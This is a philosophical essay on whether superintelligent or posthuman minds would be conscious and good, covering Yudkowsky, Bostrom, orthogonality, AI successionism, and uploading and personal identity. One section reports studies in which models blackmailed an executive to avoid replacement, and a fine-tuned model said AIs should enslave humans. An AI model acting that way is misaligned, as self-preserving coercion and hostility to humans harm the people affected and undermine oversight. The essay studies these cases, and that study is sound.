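Extropians, successionists and Bostrom all hope for minds far more intelligent than ours. Whether such minds would improve the future depends on whether they would have experiences and care about good things. Anyone who would welcome them even if they had no experiences and cared about nothing good must think intelligence is valuable in itself.

### Would a superintelligence be conscious?

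Most transhumanists accept functionalism, which allows a silicon mind to be conscious. But functionalism does not imply that every intelligent machine would be conscious, because two systems can produce the same answer through different internal processes. A chess program can beat grandmasters, but as far as anyone can tell, it feels no enjoyment. A functionalist has good reason to expect an upload to be conscious, because it would reproduce the workings of a conscious brain, but a machine designed from scratch might match all our abilities and still lack whatever makes us conscious.

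Nobody knows whether consciousness comes with intelligence in general or only with the way brains produce it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that digital minds should matter a great deal to us even if we doubt that they can feel anything, because there could be so many of them. He cites Bostrom's estimate of a quadrillion digital minds for every human. If they had only one chance in a thousand of being conscious, the expected number of conscious ones would still be a trillion per human. This makes it important to know whether digital minds would be conscious, but it isn't evidence that they would be, and conscious ones might be miserable.

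Even a conscious machine could spend eternity on something pointless or cruel, so we also need to know what it would care about.

### Yudkowsky's argument for building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, spent the late 1990s urging people to build it. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page with an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, as fast as possible.

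Yudkowsky, in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, traces his enthusiasm for intelligence to his parents, who told him that experience and maturity mattered more, especially when he questioned their religion. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When critics later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought they were making the same mistake. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee, so a superintelligence would surely be supremely moral.

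When another mailing-list member asked for the logic behind this goal, Yudkowsky (1998) gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Either nothing has any value, or at least one goal does.
2. If nothing has any value, no choice is better than any other, so people can ignore this possibility when they decide what to do.
3. People do not know what is valuable, but a superintelligence could find out.
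4. A superintelligence would do what was right.
5. Therefore people should create a superintelligence.

Step 2 looks like sound decision theory. Let u be the probability that something has value, and let V be the value of an act if so. The expected value of the act is then

u × V + (1 − u) × 0 = u × V.

The act with the highest V is best for any nonzero u, however small. Yudkowsky therefore did not need to prove that life has meaning, but he assumed that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's opinion. He expected those answers to be as strange as quantum physics.

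Bostrom objected a few days later. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind might recognise good and bad, but whether it acted on that knowledge was "a different question". He wanted engineers to give superintelligences strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival.

In his reply, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that if programmers told a machine to preserve human beings but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. He preferred to program the machine to look for correct answers, and he thought it would be immoral to ensure it was kind to humans. His warning about careless definitions was sound, and he later emphasized the same problem. But his own plan was no safer, because it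 depended entirely on step 4.

### How he changed his mind

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, was presumably one of them. If people's preferences count even when nothing has objective value, the zero in the formula is wrong, and an act that gets everyone killed is blameworthy even then.

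At first Yudkowsky treated this as a small problem to fix. By 2001 he had added a contingency plan, "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose designers had worked out a morality and built it in. He still meant to start programming as soon as his institute had enough money. He now regrets admitting his mistake a little at a time, because each concession let him repair his old strategy instead of abandoning it.

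In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky explains that he finally gave up his old view while writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process, regardless of which possibilities it steers towards. He then realized that his original design would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

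Looking back in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky identifies the central error as treating "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it. He also notes that step 2 works equally well if every outcome has a value of 100, because equally good outcomes cannot affect a choice either, so the step does not depend on meaninglessness.

### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any final goal. This generalizes the point that intelligence helps a torturer as much as a doctor.

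Yudkowsky's essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* supports the thesis by treating minds as physical systems. If an argument persuades one machine to be kind, someone could build a very similar machine that responds to the same argument by doing something else. Therefore, no argument can persuade every possible mind.

The orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but it doesn't establish how often the two would go together in the machines people actually build. A design can be possible but unlikely. For example, engineers could build a car that turned left whenever the driver steered right, but nobody worries about encountering one.

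The thesis is also easy to confuse with the denial of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. When Yudkowsky summarized the thesis for the economist Bryan Caplan, he included both the claim that AIs are not automatically nice and the claim that "moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) agreed with the first and assumed that the summary's other claims were roughly synonymous. But orthogonality could be true even if internalism is. A machine with no moral motivation would then not really be making moral judgements, though it could still predict perfectly which acts people call wrong.

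### Would better reasoners find moral truths?

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can still resist the thesis. Their argument needs three premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. A mind that discovered them would act on them.

Realists often defend the second premise by comparing morality with mathematics. Evolution shaped our brains for survival and reproduction, but we can use them to prove theorems and perhaps to see that cruelty is wrong. A machine capable of taking over the world would certainly know calculus, so it would be surprising if it could not work out ethics too. The argument is reasonable for anyone who already accepts the first premise, but it is weaker than it looks because mathematicians usually agree on a proof once they have checked it, while moral philosophers still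 disagree about the basics.

Bostrom questioned the third premise in 1998. Bentham's Bulldog, who is sympathetic to moral realism, provides evidence against the premise. He observes that people convinced by the arguments against eating meat, or for giving away most of what they have, seldom live differently as a result. If humans can accept a moral conclusion and not act on it, a machine with a much less human mind might too.

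A realist could reply that such people are partly irrational, and that a perfectly rational mind would always act on its beliefs. The realist may be right, but indifference to suffering, even if irrational, doesn't make a mind less powerful. A machine that thinks two plus two is five will build bridges that fall down, whereas a machine unmoved by suffering can build excellent ones. Such a machine could be just as deadly to people whether or not its indifference is irrational.

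### Fragile values

Orthogonality allows for machines with strange goals, but it does not show that strange goals would make the future worse. Many people imagine a galaxy of alien minds enjoying things we cannot understand, and think it would be bigoted to object. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy, but in *Value is Fragile* (2009) he denies that it would come about if people stopped trying to shape the future. He argues that a future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals came, in detail, from human morality and from our ways of improving it.

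Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that each lack one human value. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find one superb experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of achievement but not achievement itself might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend, without having done either. He also imagines a mind that shares all our values except the value we place on experience, so that it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He says he does not know whether this last mind is possible.

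The examples show that goodness depends on several things, at least for people who react to them as he does. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would find the endlessly repeated experience wonderful. Even people who find it bleak might hesitate to call it nearly worthless, since an eternity of joy is surely much better than an eternity of nothing.

The post *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile only in their initial definition, and fairly robust once they have been fully spelled out. A machine with a complete account of our values and an unrelated goal might still create a good world, provided that the extra goal does not crowd out the others. One reader added that the world can produce a great deal of something without anybody trying to maximize it, as it does with carbon dioxide. Machines might similarly produce pleasure or curiosity as a by-product of pursuing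 their goals, but they might also produce pain.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people underrate the value of futures shaped by unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a machine with a pointless goal. Its evidence is an informal Twitter poll. This explanation may be right, but such futures could still have as little value as people think.

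If a small difference in values can ruin a future, people also have reason to fear one another. Totalists think a population is better the more total welfare it contains, while critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose one world has ten trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, another has a billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and the critical level is 10. For a totalist, the second world is worth 1 per cent of the first. For a critical-level theorist, the second world is worth 1 billion × 90, or 90 billion, while the first is worth 10 trillion × −9, or minus 90 trillion. If either theorist designed the future, the other would think almost everything had been lost. "Human values" therefore cannot be a single target for engineers.

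### Evolution without enjoyment

In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how competition might also gradually eliminate what we value, even if nobody builds a machine with the wrong goals. Uploads could replace parts of their minds with standard modules that did the same work more cheaply. Those who replaced more would earn more and make more copies of themselves. Eventually, highly intelligent systems might run the economy without containing anything we would recognise as a person, or perhaps anything conscious.

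In another of his scenarios, minds remain conscious but stop having fun. Humour, art and play may have survived among our ancestors partly because they signalled a healthy brain. If future minds could prove their abilities with a simple test, those that spent time on jokes would be at a disadvantage.

A small economic disadvantage can compound into a large one. Suppose half of a society's wealth belongs to minds that enjoy themselves and increase it by 9 per cent a year, while the other half belongs to joyless minds that increase theirs by 10 per cent. After a century, the first group would own about 29 per cent, and after five centuries only about 1 per cent. Their shrinking share would not matter much if wealth could grow for ever, because they would still be getting richer, but once resources ran short, the joyless majority could outbid them or take what they had.

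Bostrom is challenging the comfortable belief that evolution naturally leads to better things, not predicting that any of this will happen. The first scenario assumes that intelligence like ours can exist without conscious experience. If it can't, competition could not remove experience, though it might still favour minds driven by fear over minds driven by delight.

Bostrom argues that if evolution leads to these scenarios by default, people could avoid them only by taking control of their own evolution. He thinks this would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. A singleton might, for instance, tax minds that enjoyed nothing and subsidize minds that enjoyed something. No country could safely adopt such a policy by itself, since its rivals would outgrow it. But a singleton powerful enough to steer evolution could also become a permanent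 tyranny, which Bostrom counts as another kind of existential catastrophe.

### Hanson on strange descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people with fears of this sort demand too much of the future. Descendants have always come to hold values that their ancestors would have found alien. A medieval peasant might have been horrified by modern views of religion, sex and authority, but few of us think the peasant was entitled to stop us from holding them. On Hanson's view, human values would keep changing even without AI, and much of the fear of AI is really a fear of the future. He counts machines that grow out of our economy and culture among our descendants, and expects their values to seem strange to us too.

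This is a good challenge to anyone who wants today's values to last forever. But the peasant loved her children, laughed at jokes and hated pain because she had almost the same kind of brain as we do. Culture has changed enormously within limits set by biology, and machines need not share those limits. Hanson can answer that language models learn from our culture and may pick up much of it. That makes the comparison more plausible, though how plausible depends on which parts they pick up.

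Our approval of modern values is also not evidence that change turns out well, because we judge the past by those same values. If the joyless minds in Bostrom's scenario made judgments at all, they would judge the past by their own values too.

### Christiano on good successors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a more selective view in 2018. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI might still be a good successor. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his remark that many people have "a strong intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants". Christiano distrusts this intuition because it compares AIs to children. Comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, and an automated soft-drinks company that spread through the galaxy in search of profit would be a less inspiring successor.

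He also thinks that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences when people decide whether to put it in charge, because its experiences would belong to one mind but its preferences could determine what happened to all the others. He argues that if we would not be happy for the AI to get what it wants, we should not expect a good future, because nobody would be aiming for one.

Christiano argues that a good successor need not be aligned. He imagines simulating a planet on which intelligent life evolves, then handing control of our world to the civilization that emerges. Nobody would have programmed its values. Before handing over control, people could check whether that civilization would have done the same for others if it had been in our position, which is a version of the golden rule.

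Christiano wants to distinguish resembling us from obeying us, which answers the objection that we would trust such a civilization only because its values resembled ours, so that it was aligned after all. A worse problem is that a simulated history of life might contain hundreds of millions of years of real animal suffering. The test could also fail if the simulated people guessed that somebody was watching.

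### Handing over to machines that reflect

Bentham's Bulldog wrote his essay as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, which published it in its newsletter. He argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, but only AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. In a footnote, he says he prefers Daniel Faggella's worthy successor to what Faggella calls an "eternal hominid kingdom".

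Like Yudkowsky, Bentham's Bulldog thinks that most possible futures would miss nearly everything of value. Yudkowsky therefore wants human values to keep guiding the future, while Bentham's Bulldog is more afraid of preserving our mistakes, since almost every past society did things that now seem appalling and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He guesses that a future following a reasonable compromise between moral theories would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible one, and that a future nobody guided would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

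Before any handover, he wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences and have done well with less important decisions. The AIs should follow objective moral truths if they find any, and otherwise look for a compromise. For example, if half of humanity would become totalists after careful reflection, totalists would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament of theories. Humans could keep the solar system and run it as they liked while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

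It would be hard to check whether the AIs are good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog says that letting humans overrule a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. We know that Carlsen is better because he wins, but we would have no comparable way to tell whether an AI's shocking moral conclusion was brilliant or mistaken. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers, who could judge the quality of the AI's arguments but might reject the very conclusions on which it was ahead of them. He also proposes requiring AIs from several companies to agree. That would help stop one company from seizing power, but AIs trained on similar writing could easily share errors.

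He answers people who dislike alien conclusions by arguing, as Hanson might, that our values will drift anyway. Fixing them permanently would be like an ancient Egyptian imposing Egyptian values on every later society. If our values must change, he would rather they change through reflection than through competition. This is a persuasive reason to prefer reflection to competition, but a weaker reason to hand over soon, because people could also reflect for a few more centuries, with AI advisers, before a decision they might be unable to reverse. He replies that humans often ignore moral advice, and that events may move too fast for them.

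### What present-day systems show

Bentham's Bulldog claims that AIs are "already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were coherent enough to hold office, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Such behaviour is some evidence that high capability and good conduct can go together. But developers work hard to make their models behave well, so this behaviour doesn't show whether intelligence leads to good conduct without that effort.

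Other experiments suggest that training matters more than intelligence. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained an OpenAI model on several thousand examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AIs should enslave humans. Its intelligence had not changed in any way that would explain this. The effect did not appear when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

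In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. Many blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, and some noted in their reasoning that this was unethical before they did it. The situation was artificial and left them few options, but it is still one of the clearest examples of the gap Bostrom described in 1998 between being able to state a moral rule and following it.

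None of this is strong evidence about whether a machine is conscious. Language models learn from text by people who often describe their feelings, so they would probably talk about feelings even if they had none. A developer can also train a model to claim that it is conscious or to deny it. Good conduct is no better as evidence, since a machine could be kind or cruel whether or not it felt anything.

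### Intelligence without experience or good aims

A superintelligence with excellent aims but no experiences might cure diseases and protect people from asteroids. It would then be valuable in the way a hospital is, for the help it gives people. If it outlived everyone who could feel anything, it would have nobody left to help.

A superintelligence without consciousness might still make discoveries. Imagine two planets that no conscious being will ever visit. One is bare rock, and the other has a computer that proves beautiful theorems. Some people will think the second planet is slightly better, because they value knowledge for its own sake. Yudkowsky disagrees, writing that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be". Even people who prefer the second planet would need a much stronger view to think that its theorems could make up for the loss of everyone who might have understood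 them.

Now suppose that the machine is conscious but has a pointless aim, and feels intense delight whenever it makes a paperclip. If pleasure is good wherever it occurs, a galaxy of these machines might be very good, and someone who values only pleasure should welcome it. But the machine's intelligence would matter only for producing more delight, so a much simpler mind that felt the same delight would be worth just as much.

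## Do people, or humankind, survive becoming posthuman?

A woman who wants to live for a thousand years wants to be alive herself at the end of them, not just for some happy and decent posthuman to exist then. Max More's hope that the same individuals will keep improving depends on whether a person can survive becoming posthuman, and so does any promise that uploading will save the people now alive. People also disagree about whether humankind would survive if all its members turned into something else.

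### Two accounts of personal identity

Two new cars of the same model may be exactly alike but are still two cars. Two people could likewise be exactly alike without being the same person. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers (2014) points out in *Mind Uploading* that if somebody killed you, you would be dead even if a twin who matched you molecule for molecule survived.

According to the psychological account of identity, a person lasts as long as her mental life continues in the right way. *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014), from More's 1995 doctoral thesis, later posted online, sets out Derek Parfit's version. Direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a habit of mind, connect one stage of a life to another. Parfit calls the connection strong if the number of links over any day is at least half the number in an ordinary life. A later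 person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of strong connection join them, the chains have the right kind of cause, and no one else is continuous with the earlier person. An old man who remembers nothing of being five still counts as that child, because strong connections link each day to the next.

According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism and lasts as long as that organism does. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson observes that what you see in the mirror appears to be an animal exactly your size.

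The two accounts almost always agree in everyday life but differ in unusual cases. Most of us think we were once embryos, which had no mental life, and this favours animalism. But if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and someone woke up with your memories and character, most people would say that you had a new body, which favours the psychological account. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one.

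### A better memory

Suppose a drug lets a woman remember everything she reads. She is the same living animal as before, so animalists will say that she has survived. She also survives on the psychological account, because she keeps her old memories, aims and character and adds to them. Max More measures psychological connection by how much of the earlier person remains in the later one, so the woman's connection to her earlier self is complete. By the same measure, someone who keeps fifty of a hundred characteristics and gains five thousand new ones has a connection of 50 per cent, although the old characteristics make up only about 1 per cent of the later person.

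Bostrom says that a person can survive larger changes when they add to her capacities than when they subtract from them, as brain damage does. He compares enhancement to education, which can transform someone's intellectual life without replacing her with someone else.

This is reassuring about much of what transhumanists want, including better health and sharper memories. But it assumes that these additions leave everything else unchanged. A woman with a thousand times her present memory might find her old ambitions childish and drop them. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), More argues that whether someone survives a change depends only on its size, not on whether it is an improvement. Someone who improved suddenly and drastically enough would cease to exist, as she might after a massive stroke.

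### Replacing the brain bit by bit

Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose surgeons replace 1 per cent of his brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same work. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. Chalmers argues as follows:

1. Dave is the same person after each month's replacement as he was before it.
2. If so, he is the same person after 100 months as he was at the start.
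3. Therefore the person with the silicon brain is Dave.

Chalmers also argues that Dave would stay conscious. If silicon could not support experience, Dave's consciousness would have to vanish when a single tiny part was replaced, or fade while he went on insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe.

The argument about identity resembles a puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but if you keep removing grains, you eventually have no heap. Perhaps Dave slowly dies in the same way. Chalmers replies that ordinary metabolism also replaces the matter in our brains, and nobody thinks this slowly kills us.

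That is a good reply on the psychological account, because Dave's mind works just as well in the last month as in the first. It is less convincing to an animalist, because metabolism replaces living tissue with living tissue, whereas each of Dave's operations leaves him with less of it. An animalist would probably say that Dave could survive with a silicon brain in a living body, much as he could survive with an artificial heart, but not once all his living parts were gone. If the new circuits were in a computer across the room, an animalist might conclude that Dave was the unconscious body on the operating table.

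### Uploading when the original is destroyed

If technicians upload a woman's mind with a scan that destroys her brain, an animalist will say that she is dead. Olson writes that a scan may leave an organism unharmed or destroy it, but cannot convert it into information and send it to a computer, any more than you could send a shoe or a dog by telegraph. He thinks the same would be true if we were brains. A material thing can change all its parts only gradually.

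The psychological account gives a less definite answer, because it depends on what counts as the right kind of cause. If the brain must continue to exist, the woman has died. More considers four versions of the account and defends one that allows almost any cause, however indirect or unreliable, provided that the earlier person plays a crucial part in producing the later one. In one of his examples, a machine in Los Angeles scans a traveller, scatters his atoms and builds an exact copy in Tokyo. More treats the traveller as having survived, and on this version of the account the woman in the computer has survived too.

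Olson raises two difficulties. The technicians could run the same scan on two computers, and two people cannot both be her. Émile Torres makes a version of this objection: if one of your two copies died, you would be alive and dead at once. The usual solution is Parfit's condition that a person survives as someone only if nobody else also continues her. But then a scan that left her unharmed would kill her, because she and the upload would both be continuous with the woman who went in. If Martians were secretly scanning your brain and running a copy, you might cease to exist, and a new person with your memories would take your place.

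One could say instead that a person survives as whoever continues her most closely. If her body survives, she is still in it; otherwise she is the upload. This deals with the Martians, but it makes her survival depend on what happens to somebody else. If the upload is a new person when her brain is left alone, it is hard to see how destroying her brain could turn that new person into her.

The other difficulty is how to tell an original from a replica. Olson imagines that two societies obtain a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain made shortly before he died. The British society wants to question a replica about his work, because they feel the man himself suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself, to attract visitors. Both would load the same scan into a computer, and the Austrians could do nothing differently from the British. If uploading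 can move a person into a computer, the difference between bringing someone back and copying him seems to disappear.

Transhumanists often reply that a person is a pattern, which can be in two computers at once just as *Moby-Dick* can be in two libraries. Olson objects that patterns cannot change. If you move chairs from a square into a circle, you get a different pattern, whereas a person can fall asleep or learn French and remain the same person. A transhumanist could say instead that a person is a process that follows a pattern, since processes can change. But two computers would then be running two processes, which again raises the question of which one is the original person.

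Olson reports another worry from the philosophers Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi, who think that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence and that material things cannot have such gaps. He says he cannot understand their argument for this. A watch that a repairer takes apart and reassembles seems to survive a gap, though unlike an upload, it gets its old parts back. Schneider and Corabi are also pessimistic about gradual uploading, because they think the same problems arise. Chalmers disagrees because a single stream of consciousness could continue without interruption during gradual uploading, which he regards as an extremely strong basis for saying that the same person is still there.

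Future discoveries might also change the debate. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before people knew about genetics, they might reasonably have said that if a woman had several partners, the father of her child was simply the man who took on the role. Genetics revealed a further fact that many people now care about. A theory of consciousness might do the same for identity, perhaps by showing that an upload who behaved exactly like the original was someone else.

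Chalmers is sympathetic to the psychological account but unsure of it. He would hesitate to upload destructively but would happily upload gradually if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life. This is reasonable given his views, but if animalism is true, gradual uploading may only kill him more slowly.

### Does it matter whether the upload is you?

Parfit thought that identity matters less than it seems to. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of your brain into two new bodies, and both people wake up with your memories and character. You cannot be both of them, and there is no reason to think you are one rather than the other, so you no longer exist. But if only one half had survived, you would have survived with it, and it would be strange to count it as a death when both do. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called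 relation R, whether or not the later person is strictly you.

If he is right, uploading could be about as good as survival even if it is not survival. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), Olson treats this as a separate question from whether uploading could move us to a computer. Walker makes a similar argument in *Personal Identity and Uploading* by distinguishing types from tokens. Two printed copies of a novel are two tokens of one type. Walker thinks uploading loses the token but saves the type, and a person may have good reason to accept that loss.

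But suppose the scan leaves Dave awake, and the upload is already chatting happily in the next room when a technician comes in to destroy the original. If relation R is all that matters, Dave should be almost as calm as he is before an ordinary night's sleep, but hardly anyone would be. Parfit could reply that the fear is natural but mistaken, as a fear of flying may be. Still, anyone who would be terrified in Dave's position should think carefully before agreeing to a scan that would destroy their brain before they could wake up.

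*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses Parfit's view to argue that transhumanists rely on two opposite theories of identity. They want to become posthuman themselves, which according to the paper makes sense only if identity is a further fact, beyond anyone's psychological and physical characteristics. But when they argue that people could become posthuman by uploading, they assume that identity is just a matter of certain patterns.

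The dilemma is awkward for people who plan to upload, but less so for someone who wants a healthy body at 170, since her hope does not depend on patterns. The first half of the dilemma is also open to question, because a man may care very much whether his projects and friendships continue without believing in any further fact about his identity. In *The Diachronic Self*, More (2014) agrees with Parfit that there is no such fact, but denies that this makes death less significant.

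Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, complains that transhumanists have yet to come to terms with doubts about whether there is a lasting self. More at least attempted to do so in his thesis. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), he asks which characteristics do most to keep someone the same person over time, and concludes that philosophers have overrated memory. A timid man with no interest in politics would not be Winston Churchill, for example, even if he suddenly remembered giving Churchill's speeches. More thinks our values matter most, because they shape what we learn, plan and want.

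Max More tests this on an example by the philosopher Raymond Martin. A painless operation would make you stronger, cleverer, more patient and more generous, but the more it improved you, the more of your past you would forget. Martin thinks most people would choose to become the person they most wanted to be, even though they would then cease to exist. More agrees that many would choose the operation, but thinks most of them would survive it. He argues that a value you would happily abolish is not really yours, so your ideal self would share your values.

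More's view fits many hopes for enhancement, but it makes a change of values look too much like death. A young revolutionary who becomes a contented banker may give up nearly all his beliefs. Old friends who say they no longer know him would still expect him to repay the money he borrowed from them. More would answer that identity comes in degrees and that responsibility may depend on lasting values. But if values matter most, an upload who had lost my memories and kept my ideals might preserve more of what I care about than a rejuvenated body whose owner had come to despise those ideals.

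More also limits how fast a person can change. On Parfit's criterion, someone could lose 40 per cent of her characteristics every day and still be the same person, because each day would preserve more than half of the links. After four days she would have only about 13 per cent of her original characteristics. But More doubts that anyone could absorb changes that quickly, and suggests that a person lasts only as long as she can assimilate what happens to her. The idea is vague, and he declines to give a figure, but it explains why somebody might survive becoming a superintelligence over a thousand years and not over a weekend.

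Even gradual change could, over ten thousand years, turn a person into a posthuman who remembers nothing of her human life and shares none of its aims. Chalmers would still count her as the same person if each stage followed reasonably closely from the one before. But someone alive today might wonder whether she had any more reason to look forward to that life than to a stranger's.

### Two histories with the same ending

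Humankind can also change a little at a time until nothing of the original remains. Suppose that in 2500 there are no biological humans, and a billion digital minds live around the Sun. In one history, they are people who uploaded by choice over several centuries, and the children they have had since. In another, a machine killed everybody and then created exactly the same minds, with false memories of having been human. If we judged only by what exists in 2500, we would have no reason to prefer one history to the other.

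Most people would prefer the first. A village whose inhabitants gradually adopt their neighbours' language may end up sounding like one whose neighbours drove the inhabitants out and moved in. It would be odd to say the same thing had happened to both villages, though someone who loved the old language could mourn it in either case.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, hopes for something like the gradual history. He predicts that people will be the first species to "design our own descendants". He thinks we can either be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and he would rather have everyone on one team.

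Altman uses the word "merge" broadly in *The Merge*. He says that the process has already begun, with phones that tell us what to do and social media that determine how we feel, and that it might go on to involve electrodes in our brains or just a close friendship with a chatbot. A woman whose best friend is a chatbot is still a human being on any theory. *The Merge* does not mention uploading, but The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) quotes Altman as saying in 2016 that he would love people to upload their brains to the cloud, and reports that he has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his own brain uploaded when he dies. If we are animals, he will not survive as the upload.

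His argument about conflict also works only if nearly everybody merges. Otherwise, the people who refused would be the other species and would face the more powerful rivals that the merge was supposed to remove.

Some supporters see merging as a way for people to stay in charge. *Humanity's Next Leap*, for example, suggests that humans may need to merge more closely with machines to keep control of the world. Altman has since backed Merge Labs, a start-up that plans to connect brains to computers. According to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*, the Financial Times reported that the company was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched. A device that only added to a brain's abilities would be more like the memory drug than like an upload.

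### Do people who want to merge want humankind to end?

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, accepts that there is a difference between transforming people and replacing them. Successionists would let separate machines displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island", while people like Altman want posthumans to be extensions of themselves. But Torres thinks that both plans lead to the end of the species, and that journalists who write only about successionism make the second plan look safer than it is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

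1. People who want to merge with machines hope that posthumans will run the world.
2. In that world, biological humans would be useless, and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes.
3. Posthumans would therefore have no reason to keep them around for long.
4. So creating posthumans would lead to the end of the human species.

Torres distinguishes between a replacement view, whose supporters accept this ending, and a coexistence view, whose supporters hope that humans and posthumans can live side by side. Torres calls that hope totally implausible.

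The third step needs more argument. People do not get rid of grandparents who have retired, and they protect forests that they could turn into farmland. Posthumans who used to be human might have parents, children or friends who had chosen to stay human. But the goodwill of some posthumans would be weak protection if they had to compete with others who had none, and humans would depend on that goodwill for as long as they existed. Torres is right to ask those who hope for coexistence how they would secure it.

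Even if the argument is sound, it does not show that everyone who wants to merge also wants the species to end, since people can expect a result without wanting it. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, and infers the danger from the likely result of what Amodei hopes for. In a post of 1 May 2026, quoted in The Nation, Altman said OpenAI wanted to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them". Neither a single post nor an essay from 2017 is strong evidence of what he wants.

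Transhumanists can also reply that a merge is very different from a replacement because it involves descent, consent and no deaths. But whether anyone dies depends on which theory of identity is true. If the psychological account is right and allows uploading, everybody in the gradual history could still be alive. If animalism is right, they all died when their bodies did, so voluntary uploading would involve as many deaths as the massacre, even though nobody was murdered.

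Consent makes a great moral difference, but it doesn't ensure that humankind survives. If everybody freely decided not to have children, nobody would be wronged, but the species would still die out. Consent may also be hard to obtain from everyone. One generation could choose for itself, but its children might be born as uploads who never had a body to give up.

Descent comes closer to explaining how humankind could survive such a change, but not every kind of descent is enough. Language models descend loosely from human writing, and a fanatic's uploaded copies descend much more strictly from a human being. It seems more important that each generation raises the next, passes on much of what it cares about, and can still recognise itself in what comes after. Even then, small changes might add up until the last generation has nothing in common with the first, just as a person can gradually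 drift far from her earlier self. Someone who values humankind as such could accept each change and still regret the overall result.

### Existential risk to whom?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Andrea Sauchelli argues that we cannot tell what counts as an existential risk to us until we know what we are. Writers on the subject often use "humanity" without defining it. Toby Ord, for instance, says it should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, while Hilary Greaves says our evolving into another species need not concern us. Sauchelli thinks these writers need a definition broad enough to include some of our descendants and narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI.

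Sauchelli considers a definition of humankind that covers *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms properly related to us, for example by ancestry and by being able to appreciate and develop our culture. An animalist might accept this definition, but transhumanists who expect to survive as uploads cannot, because uploads are not organisms. He also imagines that the environment suddenly deteriorates and people survive only by replacing everything except their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. An animalist would have to call this our extinction, even if those people later returned to bodies like ours.

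On the psychological account, our survival depends on whether our minds continue. Sauchelli argues that if a theory of the mind such as functionalism is also true, some superintelligent machines might count as some of us, so we would not necessarily be extinct in a future with only such machines. The psychological account also adds risks to the usual list. If continuity of memory is essential to our survival, an event that wiped everyone's memories could end us even if everyone's body stayed healthy. The table applies the theories to three possible futures.

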